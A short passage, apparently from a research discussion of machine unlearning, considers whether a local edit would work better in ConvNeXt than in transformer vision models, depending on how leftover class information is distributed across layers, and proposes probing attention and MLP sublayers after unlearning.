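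A local edit would be more likely to work in ConvNeXt than in the transformers if the excess were concentrated in a few ConvNeXt layers but changed smoothly with depth in the transformers. Mahaut and Baroni's smooth and irregular profiles might suggest this pattern. In the transformers, probing the attention and MLP sublayer outputs separately would also show which sublayers still add information about the class after unlearning.
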